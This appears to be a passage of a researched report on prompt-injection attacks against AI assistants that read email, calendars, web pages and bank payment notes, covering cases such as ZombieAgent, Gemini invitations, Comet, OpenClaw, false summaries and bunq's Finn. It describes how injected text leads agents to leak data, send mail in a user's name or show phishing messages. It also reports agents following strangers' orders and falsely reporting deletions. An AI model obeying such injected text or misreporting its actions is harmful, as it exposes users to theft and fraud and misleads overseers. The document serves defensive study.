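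Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack by 30 September, but OpenAI did not fix the flaw until 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. These attacks were also demonstrations by researchers, and Radware reports no theft by anyone else.

OpenAI's first rule restricted how ChatGPT could form an address, but the harm depends on what information the request sends to the site. OpenAI designed a check called Safe Url to address this more directly by detecting when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When the check detects such a request, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and looks for another way to do the task. The check also covers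 searches and page visits in Deep Research.

### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

An agent on a phone can leak data through the phone's other apps. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's mail and calendar and, on Android, open apps. The attacker put instructions in the titles of two calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings and then thanked it, Gemini opened the phone's browser at an address that contained the titles of six meetings. In a second test, the instructions were in an email's subject line, and Gemini leaked the subject of another email in the same way.

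An attacker needed only the victim's email address. Google Calendar can add invitations from anyone, from known senders only, or only after the user responds, and Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default, which is to add them from anyone. Limiting invitations to known senders might not stop a colleague or a former partner, because the calendar may already treat them as known.

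This request was easier to notice than ShadowLeak's because it left from the victim's own phone, and the browser opened in front of the user. But the site also received the phone's network address, which the researchers used to estimate the user's location. Another invitation made Gemini open the video-calling app Zoom and stream the user's camera to the attacker's meeting. Keeping sensitive files out of Gemini's reach would not have prevented that, because the attack itself created the video.

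Nassi and colleagues rated these attacks with a method adapted from car security. They score how easy an attack is on six factors, each from 0 to 3, and take the average. The factors are equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. By their description of the email theft, the sum is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Combined with the "critical" impact of stolen email, this gives a critical risk. With a set of five defences in place, they estimate

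(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17,

which counts as "unlikely" and lowers the risk to medium.

The word "likely" is misleading here, since the score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. The second score rests on the researchers' untested judgement that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. "Moderately likely" begins at 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the risk of email theft from medium to high. In the ZombieAgent case, Radware had a way past OpenAI's new rule within two months of the repair. That is a reason to doubt the months of work, although the case concerned a different product with different defences.

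The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a statement sent to them in June, before the findings became public in August, Google said it had deployed more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. It gave no dates for the individual fixes. The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live products. They ran every test on their own accounts, so nobody else was harmed.

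### Why a mailbox can open other accounts

If Ines forgets the password to her pension account, the pension provider emails her a link, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. Other services skip the password and email her a code each time she logs in. Both methods rely on only Ines reading her mail. An agent with access to her mailbox undermines that assumption, even if nobody learns her email password.

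Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed how this works in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their test, a user reading a public Reddit discussion clicked the button to summarize the page. One of the comments contained hidden instructions. The assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, started a login so that Perplexity would email a one-time code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

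The mailbox contained no code when the Comet attack began, so deleting old mail would not have helped the victim in this test. In SearchLeak, the attacker could hope to find a recent code, but Comet's assistant could make a service send one. Willison describes the same general danger, in which an agent starts account recovery and then collects the code from Gmail. A mailbox's value to an attacker therefore depends on the accounts it can be used to reset as well as the messages in it.

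Browsers enforce a *same-origin policy*, which stops code on a Reddit page from reading a Gmail page open in the next tab. This policy did not restrict Comet's assistant, because it moved between sites as the user would, with the user's logins. Sending the data out was also hard to distinguish from normal use, because the data went to a well-known site that the user had chosen to visit. A list of approved sites would probably have let it through.

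Chaikin and Sahib's published demonstration involved only a mailbox and a Perplexity account, and had no real victim, but they warn that such an attack could also reach bank accounts and company systems. They reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete, but on 13 August the flaw appeared fixed. Brave published the details on 20 August, then found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack and reported it again.

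Perplexity already knew about the danger to mailboxes because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that the firm's testers built several working attacks and recorded one in April 2025. In each, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. Perplexity's head of security credits the audit with helping to close these gaps before launch. Three months after that recording, Brave also got data out of Gmail when the user had asked only for a summary. Trail of Bits' attacks may well have stopped working by then, but the assistant still followed instructions on a page and could still open the user's mail.

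### OpenClaw and leaks by email

The companies that own the products above can repair them centrally. OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to a language model of their choice. Peter Steinberger created it under the name Clawdbot. It can read and answer email, use messaging apps, control a browser and run commands on the computer. Each user decides how much of this it may do without asking.

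Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (9 June 2026) is the fullest published test of how an OpenClaw agent handles a mailbox. Varonis gave an agent called Pinchy a Gmail inbox of invented business mail, including fake passwords and customer records, and ran the agent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each test used two sets of standing instructions. One covered only productivity, and the other also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders.

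In the first test, someone writing from an outside address claimed to be a team leader called Dan who needed access to a company system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and emailed the sender login details for cloud services, databases and servers. In the second, an outsider casually asked for the week's customer export, and Pinchy sent a file on 247 companies with contact details, contract dates and about $1.28 million in monthly revenue. The agent's owner had not asked for either message. Pinchy failed both tests under both sets of instructions, even though the stricter set told it to make the check that would have exposed the sender.

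Pinchy did better with fake websites. With the stricter instructions, it blocked a gift-card scam immediately. Without them, it opened the page and filled in the form with made-up credentials before it identified the scam. In the last test, it inspected a request to connect a malicious app to the Google account and stopped before granting access. Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at spotting suspicious addresses and login pages, but worse at judging whether a colleague would really make a particular request. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from four scenarios, and Varonis does not report how many times it ran each one.

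Varonis calls the two leaks "agent phishing" rather than indirect prompt injection, because the emails made believable requests to the agent and hid no instructions in data. It admits that the boundary is grey. Dan's email still fits the usual definition of an injection, because it was text from a stranger that got the agent to do something its owner had not asked for. The distinction is useful when choosing a defence, because a filter that looks for disguised commands may miss a polite request for a spreadsheet, whereas a check on the sender's address would have stopped both leaks.

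There was no flaw here for a supplier to fix, and nobody lost anything because the data was fake. Varonis recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent writes to a new address. OpenClaw can already ask for such approval. In a test in *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Snyk emailed his own agent from another address, posed as himself and asked for a settings file that often contains keys to other services. The agent asked him whether it should reply. Snyk says that the agent asks by default, but that many users have publicly described setups that answer mail automatically.

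An email the agent sends usually leaves a copy in the sent folder, so the owner is more likely to discover the leak than with ShadowLeak. The agent's own account is less dependable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed OpenClaw agents for two weeks in an isolated laboratory, where the agents had email accounts and few restrictions. The agents disclosed sensitive information and followed orders from people who were not their owners. They also sometimes reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

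The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the Dutch data protection authority had advised people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data, because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers.

### What saved memory adds

Most of these attacks end with the conversation or task in which the agent reads the attacker's text. Saved memory can make them last, as in the CoSnitch attack on Copilot. In the notation of He and colleagues, a conversation normally begins with the user's task *Tᵤ* and no tool results, so a stranger's text cannot affect the first action. An assistant with saved notes *M* begins each conversation with

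*H₁* = (*M*, *Tᵤ*).

If an attacker gets an instruction into *M*, it is present from the first step of every later conversation, even those where the assistant reads no mail.

ChatGPT's memory is on by default, and OpenAI had tried to protect it from such attacks. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connected account such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's address from a saved note. The ZombieAgent researchers got past both restrictions. The user had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT only once for it to save two instructions from the file. One made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering any message, even in a new chat. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned, so the amount available to steal grew with use. Radware says an attacker could continuously take every conversation between the user and ChatGPT this way.

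A planted calendar invitation can also work more than once, but less reliably. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classes its persistence as dependent on retrieval, meaning the instruction can take effect only when the user asks about the calendar and the assistant fetches that entry. Even then, it may fail. Deleting the invitation removes the instruction. An instruction in memory can remain after the product is repaired, because blocking new instructions from memory does not by itself delete old ones. Radware does not report whether OpenAI's December repair deleted them.

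An OpenClaw agent can edit the files that hold its standing instructions. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw loads these files into the context on every turn and keeps the agent's long-term memory and daily logs in other files. An injected instruction could therefore change the agent's standing instructions as well as its notes about the owner. The security firm Imperva warns, according to The Hacker News, that one widely shared piece of content could quietly compromise many OpenClaw agents through their memory, which is on by default. Imperva demonstrated a narrower attack, in which hidden text in a shared contact made an agent download and run a program. OpenClaw has since fixed that flaw.

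An attacker can also cause harm by changing the assistant's memory, without stealing data. In another ZombieAgent demonstration, the researchers changed the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice.

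## False summaries, forwards and replies in email

Besides stealing data, an attacker who hijacks an email assistant can make it tell its user something false, forward a message to someone the attacker has chosen, or write and send a message in the user's name. Protections against leaks mostly don't stop these attacks. For example, blocking outside images and web addresses would not prevent a false summary, which goes to the assistant's own user, or the forwarding of an invoice within the company.

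A user may make a payment or give out a password because of a false summary, so an assistant that can only summarise is less safe than its lack of payment and sending tools suggests.

### A false warning in Gemini's summary

In July 2025 a researcher showed how to put a fake security alert into the email summaries of Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for business users. The researcher reported it to 0DIN, the Mozilla Foundation's reward programme for people who find flaws in AI products. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email with harmless visible text and a hidden instruction. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning that looked as if it came from Google. It said that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

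The email needed no link or attachment, but the victim had to ring the number. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but each victim would still have to act. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and this one worked even after Google had published countermeasures.

Google responded with a list of protections, reported in Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). It trains its models against a growing collection of malicious instructions, and Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries and asks for confirmation before some actions, such as deleting tasks. Only the training applies to this attack, because the warning contained a phone number instead of a link and Gemini took no action for the user to confirm. According to Tom's Guide, Google said it had no evidence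 of real attacks using this method.

The security firm Permiso found the same weakness in Microsoft Copilot. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the recipient clicked the summary button and got an "Action Required" section that looked like a Microsoft security notice. Copilot could also add internal company information to the message, so an attacker could use details they had never seen. Underhill's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti of Permiso was struck less by Copilot following the injected instructions than by how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's own window. Ahmeti's impression does not show how many users would believe such a notice.

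Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) links Permiso's finding to CVE-2026-26133, which has a severity score of 7.1. The ratings behind the score match those Microsoft gave SearchLeak, with one addition: a "low" loss of integrity, the CVSS term for tampering with data. The impact part of the formula becomes

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22)] ≈ 4.22.

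Adding about 2.84 for exploitability, as before, gives roughly 7.05, which the standard rounds up to 7.1, compared with 6.5 for SearchLeak. The integrity rating probably represents the falsified summary, in which case putting a fake notice into a company's own assistant adds only 0.6 points. The formula doesn't account for an employee who believes the notice and gives away a password. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists an official fix and no exploitation.

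### A wrong amount in an ordinary summary

A wrong figure in a dull summary gives the user less reason to be suspicious than a fake security alert, which has to persuade them that something unusual has happened.

In August 2026 Ben Gibney of the security firm Forcepoint tested how easily an email could cause a false summary. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) summarises a Dark Reading article of 25 August that very probably covers this test, although the summary names no researchers. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small summariser for Outlook that sent each email to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5. He prepared two versions of an email that mentioned an invoice. They looked almost identical on screen, but one contained hidden text with a different date and amount, and an instruction not to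 mention the change.

Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and summarised each version ten times. Every summary of the altered email gave the false date and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None included the deadline or the person's name, both of which appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email. None of the false summaries hinted that the email contained two conflicting sets of facts.

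The ten-out-of-ten result is closer to one observation than ten. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, to zero, so repeated runs on the same email were likely to come out much alike. The test used one email and one model with no safeguards, a setup Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. A laboratory test on an unprotected summariser can't prove that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, although ReversingLabs reports Gibney as saying that this one does.

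Gibney's next test, published on 28 September, is more interesting because some versions of the attack used no hidden text or instructions. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an email with a forged thread in its body, where a second "message" with a later date changed the invoice from €8,650 to €46,200. Gibney placed this message in plain view, below a long gap or out of sight, and tried each placement with and without an explicit instruction to the model.

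Each of the six versions was summarised ten times, and all 60 summaries contained the false amount and date, according to *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the results. This included the summaries of an email with nothing hidden and no instruction. In the three versions with an instruction, the summaries also left out all four true facts that Gibney was tracking. The instruction was therefore not needed to get the false details into the summaries, and seems to have mattered more for keeping the true facts out. This test also used an unprotected summariser at temperature zero, and 三村 cautions against treating the result as a flaw in Claude or Outlook.

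The version with everything in plain view is barely an injection. Like a forged invoice, it supplies a false fact and lets the reader draw the wrong conclusion, so a filter that looks for hidden text or commands would find nothing. But a person who opened the email could see both amounts, ask why they differed, and perhaps notice that two supposed messages had arrived as one. A mail server also has a record of which messages really arrived. In the August test, Gibney's summariser merged each email's headers and body into a single string before passing it to the model, and in such a string a forged sender line looks much like a real one.

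### Emails written for a person and an assistant

Criminals have begun to send phishing emails that target AI summaries as well as people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security firm Barracuda described in research published on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient ignored the email, the assistant might still describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary, and the recipient might go back to it.

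Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the summariser to add a false priority action to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change could send the supplier's money to the attacker. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, explains that the attacker wants the assistant to present the fraudulent request as its own recommendation, not just repeat it.

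These emails show what criminals tried, but neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports that an assistant obeyed one or that a company paid. Whether an assistant obeys depends heavily on the product, because some programs may strip out hidden text before the model sees the email. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was. It also sells email security, and Security Boulevard's *Barracuda Networks Enlists AI to Protect Email Systems* (2026) describes how the company promotes its product for mailboxes that AI agents read and manage. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the emails exist, but a handful of examples from Barracuda can't show that they are common.

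### How a person can complete the attack

The invoice email is a new form of *business email compromise*, an old fraud in which a criminal takes over or impersonates an email account, often a supplier's or an executive's, to redirect a payment. Australia's national cyber security centre says small businesses are frequent targets because their payment approvals often rely on trust and email instead of an independent check, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*.

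In ordinary email fraud, the employee sees the fraudulent email and can judge it by the sender's address, the tone or the timing. A summary removes most of those clues. The employee may see only a line about updating a supplier's bank details, worded like the genuine tasks around it. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, says people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

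Suppose Ines has taken away her assistant's payment tool. The stranger's email makes the assistant write in its summary that her landlord has a new bank account. Ines opens her banking app, enters the new number and pays the rent. The payment looks normal to her bank because she made it herself from her own phone. A monitor on the assistant's tool calls would not have flagged anything either, because the assistant only read her mail, as she had asked.

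Gibney, quoted by ReversingLabs, argues that "the real business impact emerges when AI gains agentic capabilities", such as permission to send emails or approve requests. Those permissions make an attack faster and can remove the last person who might object. But business email compromise was already costly before software could pay an invoice by itself, because criminals persuaded people to pay, and a false summary can reach the same people.

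### An invoice forwarded towards accounts payable

On 22 October 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that also included an instruction for an email agent. Four days later it published *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the fraud in detail.

The visible part was a conventional invoice scam in which the criminals impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and billed recipients for about $88,000. The emails appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, and included a forged chain of replies to make it look as if a discussion was already under way. The emails offered a 10 per cent discount that would soon expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts.

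The hidden instruction was to forward the email, with its PDF attachment unchanged, to what looked like an address for accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, at the recipient's company. Trent infers that the attacker had researched the targets. The plan could work only if the address existed and the controller had an agent with permission to forward mail.

If both conditions held, the forward could have helped the criminals a good deal. An invoice forwarded by the financial controller looks as if it has the controller's approval, so it is less likely to be questioned than one from an unknown outsider. Trent points out that the forwarded invoice could enter a payment queue, start an automated process or reach a person who expects such messages. Because the agent would not have to pay anyone or disclose a secret, taking away its payment tool would make no difference, and a monitor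 for data leaks would record one colleague forwarding an invoice to another.

Most of this had already appeared in a larger campaign two months earlier. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in early August Microsoft found more than a million emails in which criminals posed as company executives and asked accounts payable departments for nearly $50,000. These emails also contained a forged thread, in this case between the executive and the software company ServiceNow. The main difference is that the August criminals wrote directly to the people who pay, while the October criminals wrote to the controller and hoped that an agent would forward the invoice. Without an agent to exploit, a fraudster would have to deceive the controller or break into the mailbox to get a forward from the controller's real account.

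A fraudster loses almost nothing by adding the instruction, because the email still works as an ordinary fraud if no agent reads it, but the addition does make the email easier to catch. Sublime's software used the hidden text as one sign of an attack, along with signs common to many invoice frauds, such as a request for money from a first-time sender. Hidden text alone doesn't prove that the target is an AI assistant, since Microsoft (2026) saw invisible characters used for another purpose in a high-volume phishing campaign.

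Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never showed the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent doesn't name the models or give counts. A model that repeated the instruction in its summary may have helped the user by accident, because a controller could then see a line that was invisible in the email. A model that never showed the hidden text may not have received it, or may have ignored it, in which case different wording might have worked.

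Trent does not report that any agent forwarded the invoice or that any company paid it. The attempted fraud matters mainly because the October instruction targeted an assistant that works for the recipient. In June, two Sublime employees, Scholten and Filar (2026), had written in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection the firm saw in real mail was meant to trick AI security tools into passing an email as harmless. Trent considers attacks on assistants experimental and expects them to spread as more companies let agents act on mail. The prediction is reasonable, but one campaign is weak evidence for it, and Sublime Security sells protection against this threat.

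### A resignation letter the user never wrote

An agent that can write email can compose a new message in the user's name, which is worse than forwarding one from a fraudster. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) gives an example from the company's own tests. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click and type on websites where the user has logged in.

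OpenAI had trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model proposed an injection, and a simulator returned the agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revised the injection and tried again, repeating this several times. Training rewarded it for attacks that worked. In one attack it found, a malicious email was already in the user's inbox when the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, followed its instruction and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

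The chief executive would have had little technical reason to doubt the letter. Checks for forged senders test whether an email came from the account shown as the sender, and this one did. The user would probably have noticed soon, because the out-of-office reply was missing and resignations tend to prompt a response. A criminal who wanted money would do better with a less noticeable message, such as a note to accounts payable confirming a supplier's new bank details. That would give the criminal much of the benefit of breaking into a mailbox without having to steal a password.

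This was a test, and nobody actually resigned. The attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning after each attempt, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder, the updated agent notices this injection and asks the user how to proceed. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

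OpenAI advises users to give the agent specific tasks instead of a general order to handle their email. This is sensible, but the user in its example had asked for something quite specific. OpenAI also tells users to read confirmation requests carefully, since it designed its agents to ask before consequential actions such as sending an email. In the post, OpenAI does not say whether the agent asked before it sent the resignation letter. A user who saw the letter in a confirmation request would almost certainly refuse, but a financial controller asked to confirm forwarding an invoice to accounts payable might well agree, because forwarding invoices is part of the job.

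## Attacks on banks' own assistants through payment notes and invoices

A bank's own assistant can read text from strangers even if it has no access to the customer's email, because payers write notes on their transfers and customers upload invoices from suppliers. In 2026, two groups of researchers published attacks that used this text against assistants that banks had built into their apps or websites. Some customers also let personal AI agents into their accounts, as CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports, but a bank has much less control over what those agents read and do.

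The Dutch online bank bunq launched its assistant, Finn, in December 2023 to replace the search function in its app (Wilson, 2026, *How bunq's Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*). Customers could ask what they had spent at Amazon that year without going through menus. According to bunq (2025), customers most often ask Finn "How much did I spend on groceries this month?", which it can answer only from transaction records. *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, a case study by Anthropic, whose models bunq uses, adds that Finn reads receipts and investigates failed payments by checking the customer's cards, accounts, balances and transactions.

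Other banks' assistants have different powers. Revolut's assistant can read transactions, investments and cards, freeze a lost card and buy mobile data plans in the app (Revolut, 2026). Starling's assistant, launched in March 2026, can set up automatic transfers into a customer's savings pots and organise bill payments, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). The bank's earlier AI tools could only analyse data and show the results. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reported that Lloyds planned to go further, with an assistant that would make a payment after the customer had discussed it in the chat.

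### A stranger's text in the account history

A bank transfer in euros can carry up to 140 characters of free text. According to EACT, the European association of corporate treasurers, this text helps recipients match payments to their open invoices. Recipients normally can't refuse a transfer, and a business prints its account number on every invoice, so almost anyone with a few cents can add text to its records.

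People were misusing payment notes before banks had AI assistants. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, has warned that abusers use the text of payments to send threatening or harassing messages to victims of domestic violence. The payments are typically below 10 Australian dollars and can be as low as one cent. Once a bank connects an assistant to its transaction records, such notes also enter a language model's context.

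A malicious note is harder to remove than a malicious email. Ines can delete a stranger's email, but she normally can't delete a transaction from her bank's records. The note will eventually stop affecting answers about recent payments, but it may have an effect again when she asks about the whole year.

### A false login request inside bunq's app

Blue41, a security venture from the DistriNet research unit at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a payment note to make Finn show a customer a phishing message. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker's only step was to send the customer 0.02 euros with an instruction in the note.

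Later the customer opened the app and asked a routine question, such as what their recent transactions were. The assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and followed the instruction in the note. Its answer contained what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

The false warning in Gemini's email summaries had worked in much the same way, but this message appeared inside the bank's own app, where customers expect requests about their login. It could also mention the customer's real transactions, even if the attacker didn't know them, because the model had them in its context.

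Vissers and Van hamme call this a controlled demonstration. They mention no real victim and do not report that anyone entered a password in response.

#### Which bank it was

Blue41 named bunq in the title of the first version of its page, dated 29 April 2026, but the page now refers only to "a leading European bank". The researchers themselves therefore identified the bank, and press reports that name bunq are right. Blue41 has not publicly explained the change, and its home page still lists bunq among other organisations. The case got little notice until 10 June, when Vissers posted a link to it on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers. In the thread, *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026), readers reported the next day that the link led only to Blue41's home page.

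The thread's title also gives the amount as one cent, while the text of both versions of the page gives two.

#### Why the filters missed the note

Bunq already had filters against injected instructions. In Blue41's tests, a filter caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed the one used in the demonstration, which resembled ordinary transaction data.

A filter that examines only the payment note misses the circumstances that make it harmful. In a list of payments on a screen, the text would only have looked odd. It became dangerous when the assistant retrieved it, placed it beside the customer's question and wrote an answer that the customer would take as the bank's own. Chang and colleagues' document example shows the same problem, but payment notes are harder to filter because they are so short. Genuine notes are full of abbreviations, reference numbers and half-sentences,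 so a strict filter would probably block many of them.

Blue41, which sells software that monitors what an assistant retrieves and writes, concludes that filters need support from other controls, including such software. The argument about isolated text is still sound, but Blue41 gives no figures for how many injections the bank's filters caught or how many harmless notes they blocked.

#### How serious it was

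Some readers of the Hacker News thread doubted that the attack would matter much. One argued that a customer would have to receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about that transfer and then click the link in its answer. Vissers agreed that this was not a "one-click account takeover" but said the customer need not ask about the transfer, or even notice the two cents, because any normal question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions could also retrieve the note. Finn's customers ask about spending more than anything else, so this condition is easy to meet.

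Another reader pointed out that a bank transfer identifies the sender's account. This is a deterrent that anonymous email lacks, though a criminal may use an account in someone else's name. Sending notes to 10,000 customers would cost only 200 euros, but the attacker would also need their account numbers, and banks can look for bursts of tiny payments.

The last condition, that the customer believes the message, is the hardest to assess. A password alone may not open the account if the bank also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or an approval on the customer's phone, but a fake login page can collect the code too. Nobody has measured how many customers would comply with such a request from their bank's assistant.

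#### What the bank changed

Blue41 discussed several remedies with the bank: giving the assistant fewer notes, marking them more clearly as data, restricting links in its answers, and watching for unusual output. Blue41 writes that the repairs, which it checked together with the bank, resolved the flaw. It does not specify which remedies the bank adopted, and Willison complained about this in the thread.

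The model doesn't always need to see the payment notes. Ordinary software can fetch and display a plain list of recent payments without passing them through a model. Even the question about groceries may need only the names of shops and the amounts, since most people pay for groceries by card and not by transfer. But a customer who asks whether the refund for a cancelled flight has arrived may need the assistant to search the notes. If a bank removed them from the context entirely, the assistant could no longer answer some of the questions it handles better than a search box.

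Finn also divides its work among several models. In a July 2026 interview sponsored by Amazon's cloud business, The Stack describes how a smaller model searches the accounts for a missing payment and passes only a short result to a larger one, which answers the customer. Benjamin Kleppe, who leads machine learning engineering at bunq, says this design makes answers better, faster and cheaper. It may also help security a little, because the larger model sees less of what strangers wrote. However, if the smaller model follows an instruction in a note, it can pass that instruction on in its result, so the larger model can't safely trust the result either.

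### Outside code in a business account

Blue41's attacker could change only what the assistant wrote, but in a second case the assistant's answer ran an outsider's program in the customer's browser. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (10 August 2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm found the flaw while using the firm's business account at an unnamed bank. The bank had introduced an assistant that could list transactions, read uploaded invoices and add payees.

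The researcher, who had only wanted to find a transaction, asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained web code. The assistant repeated the name in its answer, and the browser ran the code as part of the bank's own page instead of displaying it as text. The first harmless test program ran within two minutes after the researcher started using the assistant.

This flaw, known as *cross-site scripting* or XSS, is one of the oldest on the web. Websites prevent it by converting outside text into harmless characters before displaying it. The bank's page did not do this reliably with the assistant's answers, perhaps because its developers thought of them as the bank's own text. A year earlier, researchers had found the same kind of flaw in Lenovo's customer service chatbot, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious*.

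#### From the invoice and the payment note to the session

At first the researcher could attack only their own account, because a victim would have had to paste the malicious request into the chat. Positive Security then tried two kinds of text that someone other than the account holder could supply.

The first was a PDF invoice in which the firm hid text that contained the code and steered the assistant's answer. When the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran. Businesses do this every day with invoices from new suppliers, so the customer in this version behaves normally.

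The second was a pair of one-cent transfers with the harmful text in the notes. The euro payment system limits which characters a note may contain, so Positive Security considers this kind of attack highly unlikely on an ordinary banking page, but the limit did not protect the assistant.

In both versions, the code loaded a larger program from the researchers' server. This program ran inside the customer's *session*, the period after login during which the bank's systems accept requests from the browser as the customer's own. It requested the customer's email address from the bank and sent it to an outside server. A content security policy, the browser rule that Aim Labs had to get around in EchoLeak, could have blocked the outside program or the transmission, but the bank's page had no policy that blocked either.

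#### Limits of the demonstration

The program retrieved just an email address. Positive Security writes that only the second authentication factor protecting the money limited what else it could do in the session. The firm does not describe trying to bypass that factor. It used its own company's account, so no other customer was affected.

The demonstration with the transfers is also less complete than the one with the invoice. The firm stopped refining the payment notes early because it was wary of sending many such payments through live banking systems. In its video, the customer's request to the assistant repeats some of the instructions, which a real victim wouldn't type. The video does show that text from a payment note could end up as running code, but not that an ordinary request for the month's transactions would have been enough. Positive Security states in its opening summary that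 such a request can trigger the attack. That may well be true, since the firm thought it could fit everything into a single note, but the evidence for the invoice attack is stronger.

The bank's system automatically forwarded one of the test conversations to a human support agent. If the employee's screen also ran code from the conversation, which was not tested, the attack could have reached the employee's account, with whatever access to customers that employee had. The bank also advertises AI agents that continuously analyse transactions, but whether they would have flagged the strange notes or followed the instructions in them is also untested.

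#### How the bank responded

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and had to ask again on 15 July. The bank acknowledged the report at 14:06 that day and wrote about two and a half hours later, at 16:34, that the issue should be fixed. At 17:15 the researchers said that, after a quick test, the page now seemed to convert the assistant's answers to harmless text every time.

The bank at first mistakenly classed the flaw as "reflective", meaning that the code returns only to the person who entered it, and concluded that nobody could use it against other customers. This would have been correct for the researcher's first test, in which the customer typed the payee's name, but the text in the invoice and the transfers came from someone else. The bank accepted this after Positive Security explained it.

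A security team that traces an assistant's answer back to the chat finds the customer's own question, and may not check which records the assistant read before answering. A bank that makes this mistake could give a serious report low priority.

### A deceived customer and a hijacked session

Blue41's attack works only if the customer believes a message and acts on it, so someone who closes the app and calls the bank is safe. Positive Security's attack runs code as soon as the answer appears, even if the customer doesn't believe anything it says. Neither attack counts as a completed theft, because no money moved.

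The second attack is worse for the customer, but the flaw behind it is easier for the bank to fix. Web developers have known for decades how to stop a page from running outside text as code, and the bank did so in an afternoon. No comparable fix exists for a model that follows an instruction in a payment note.
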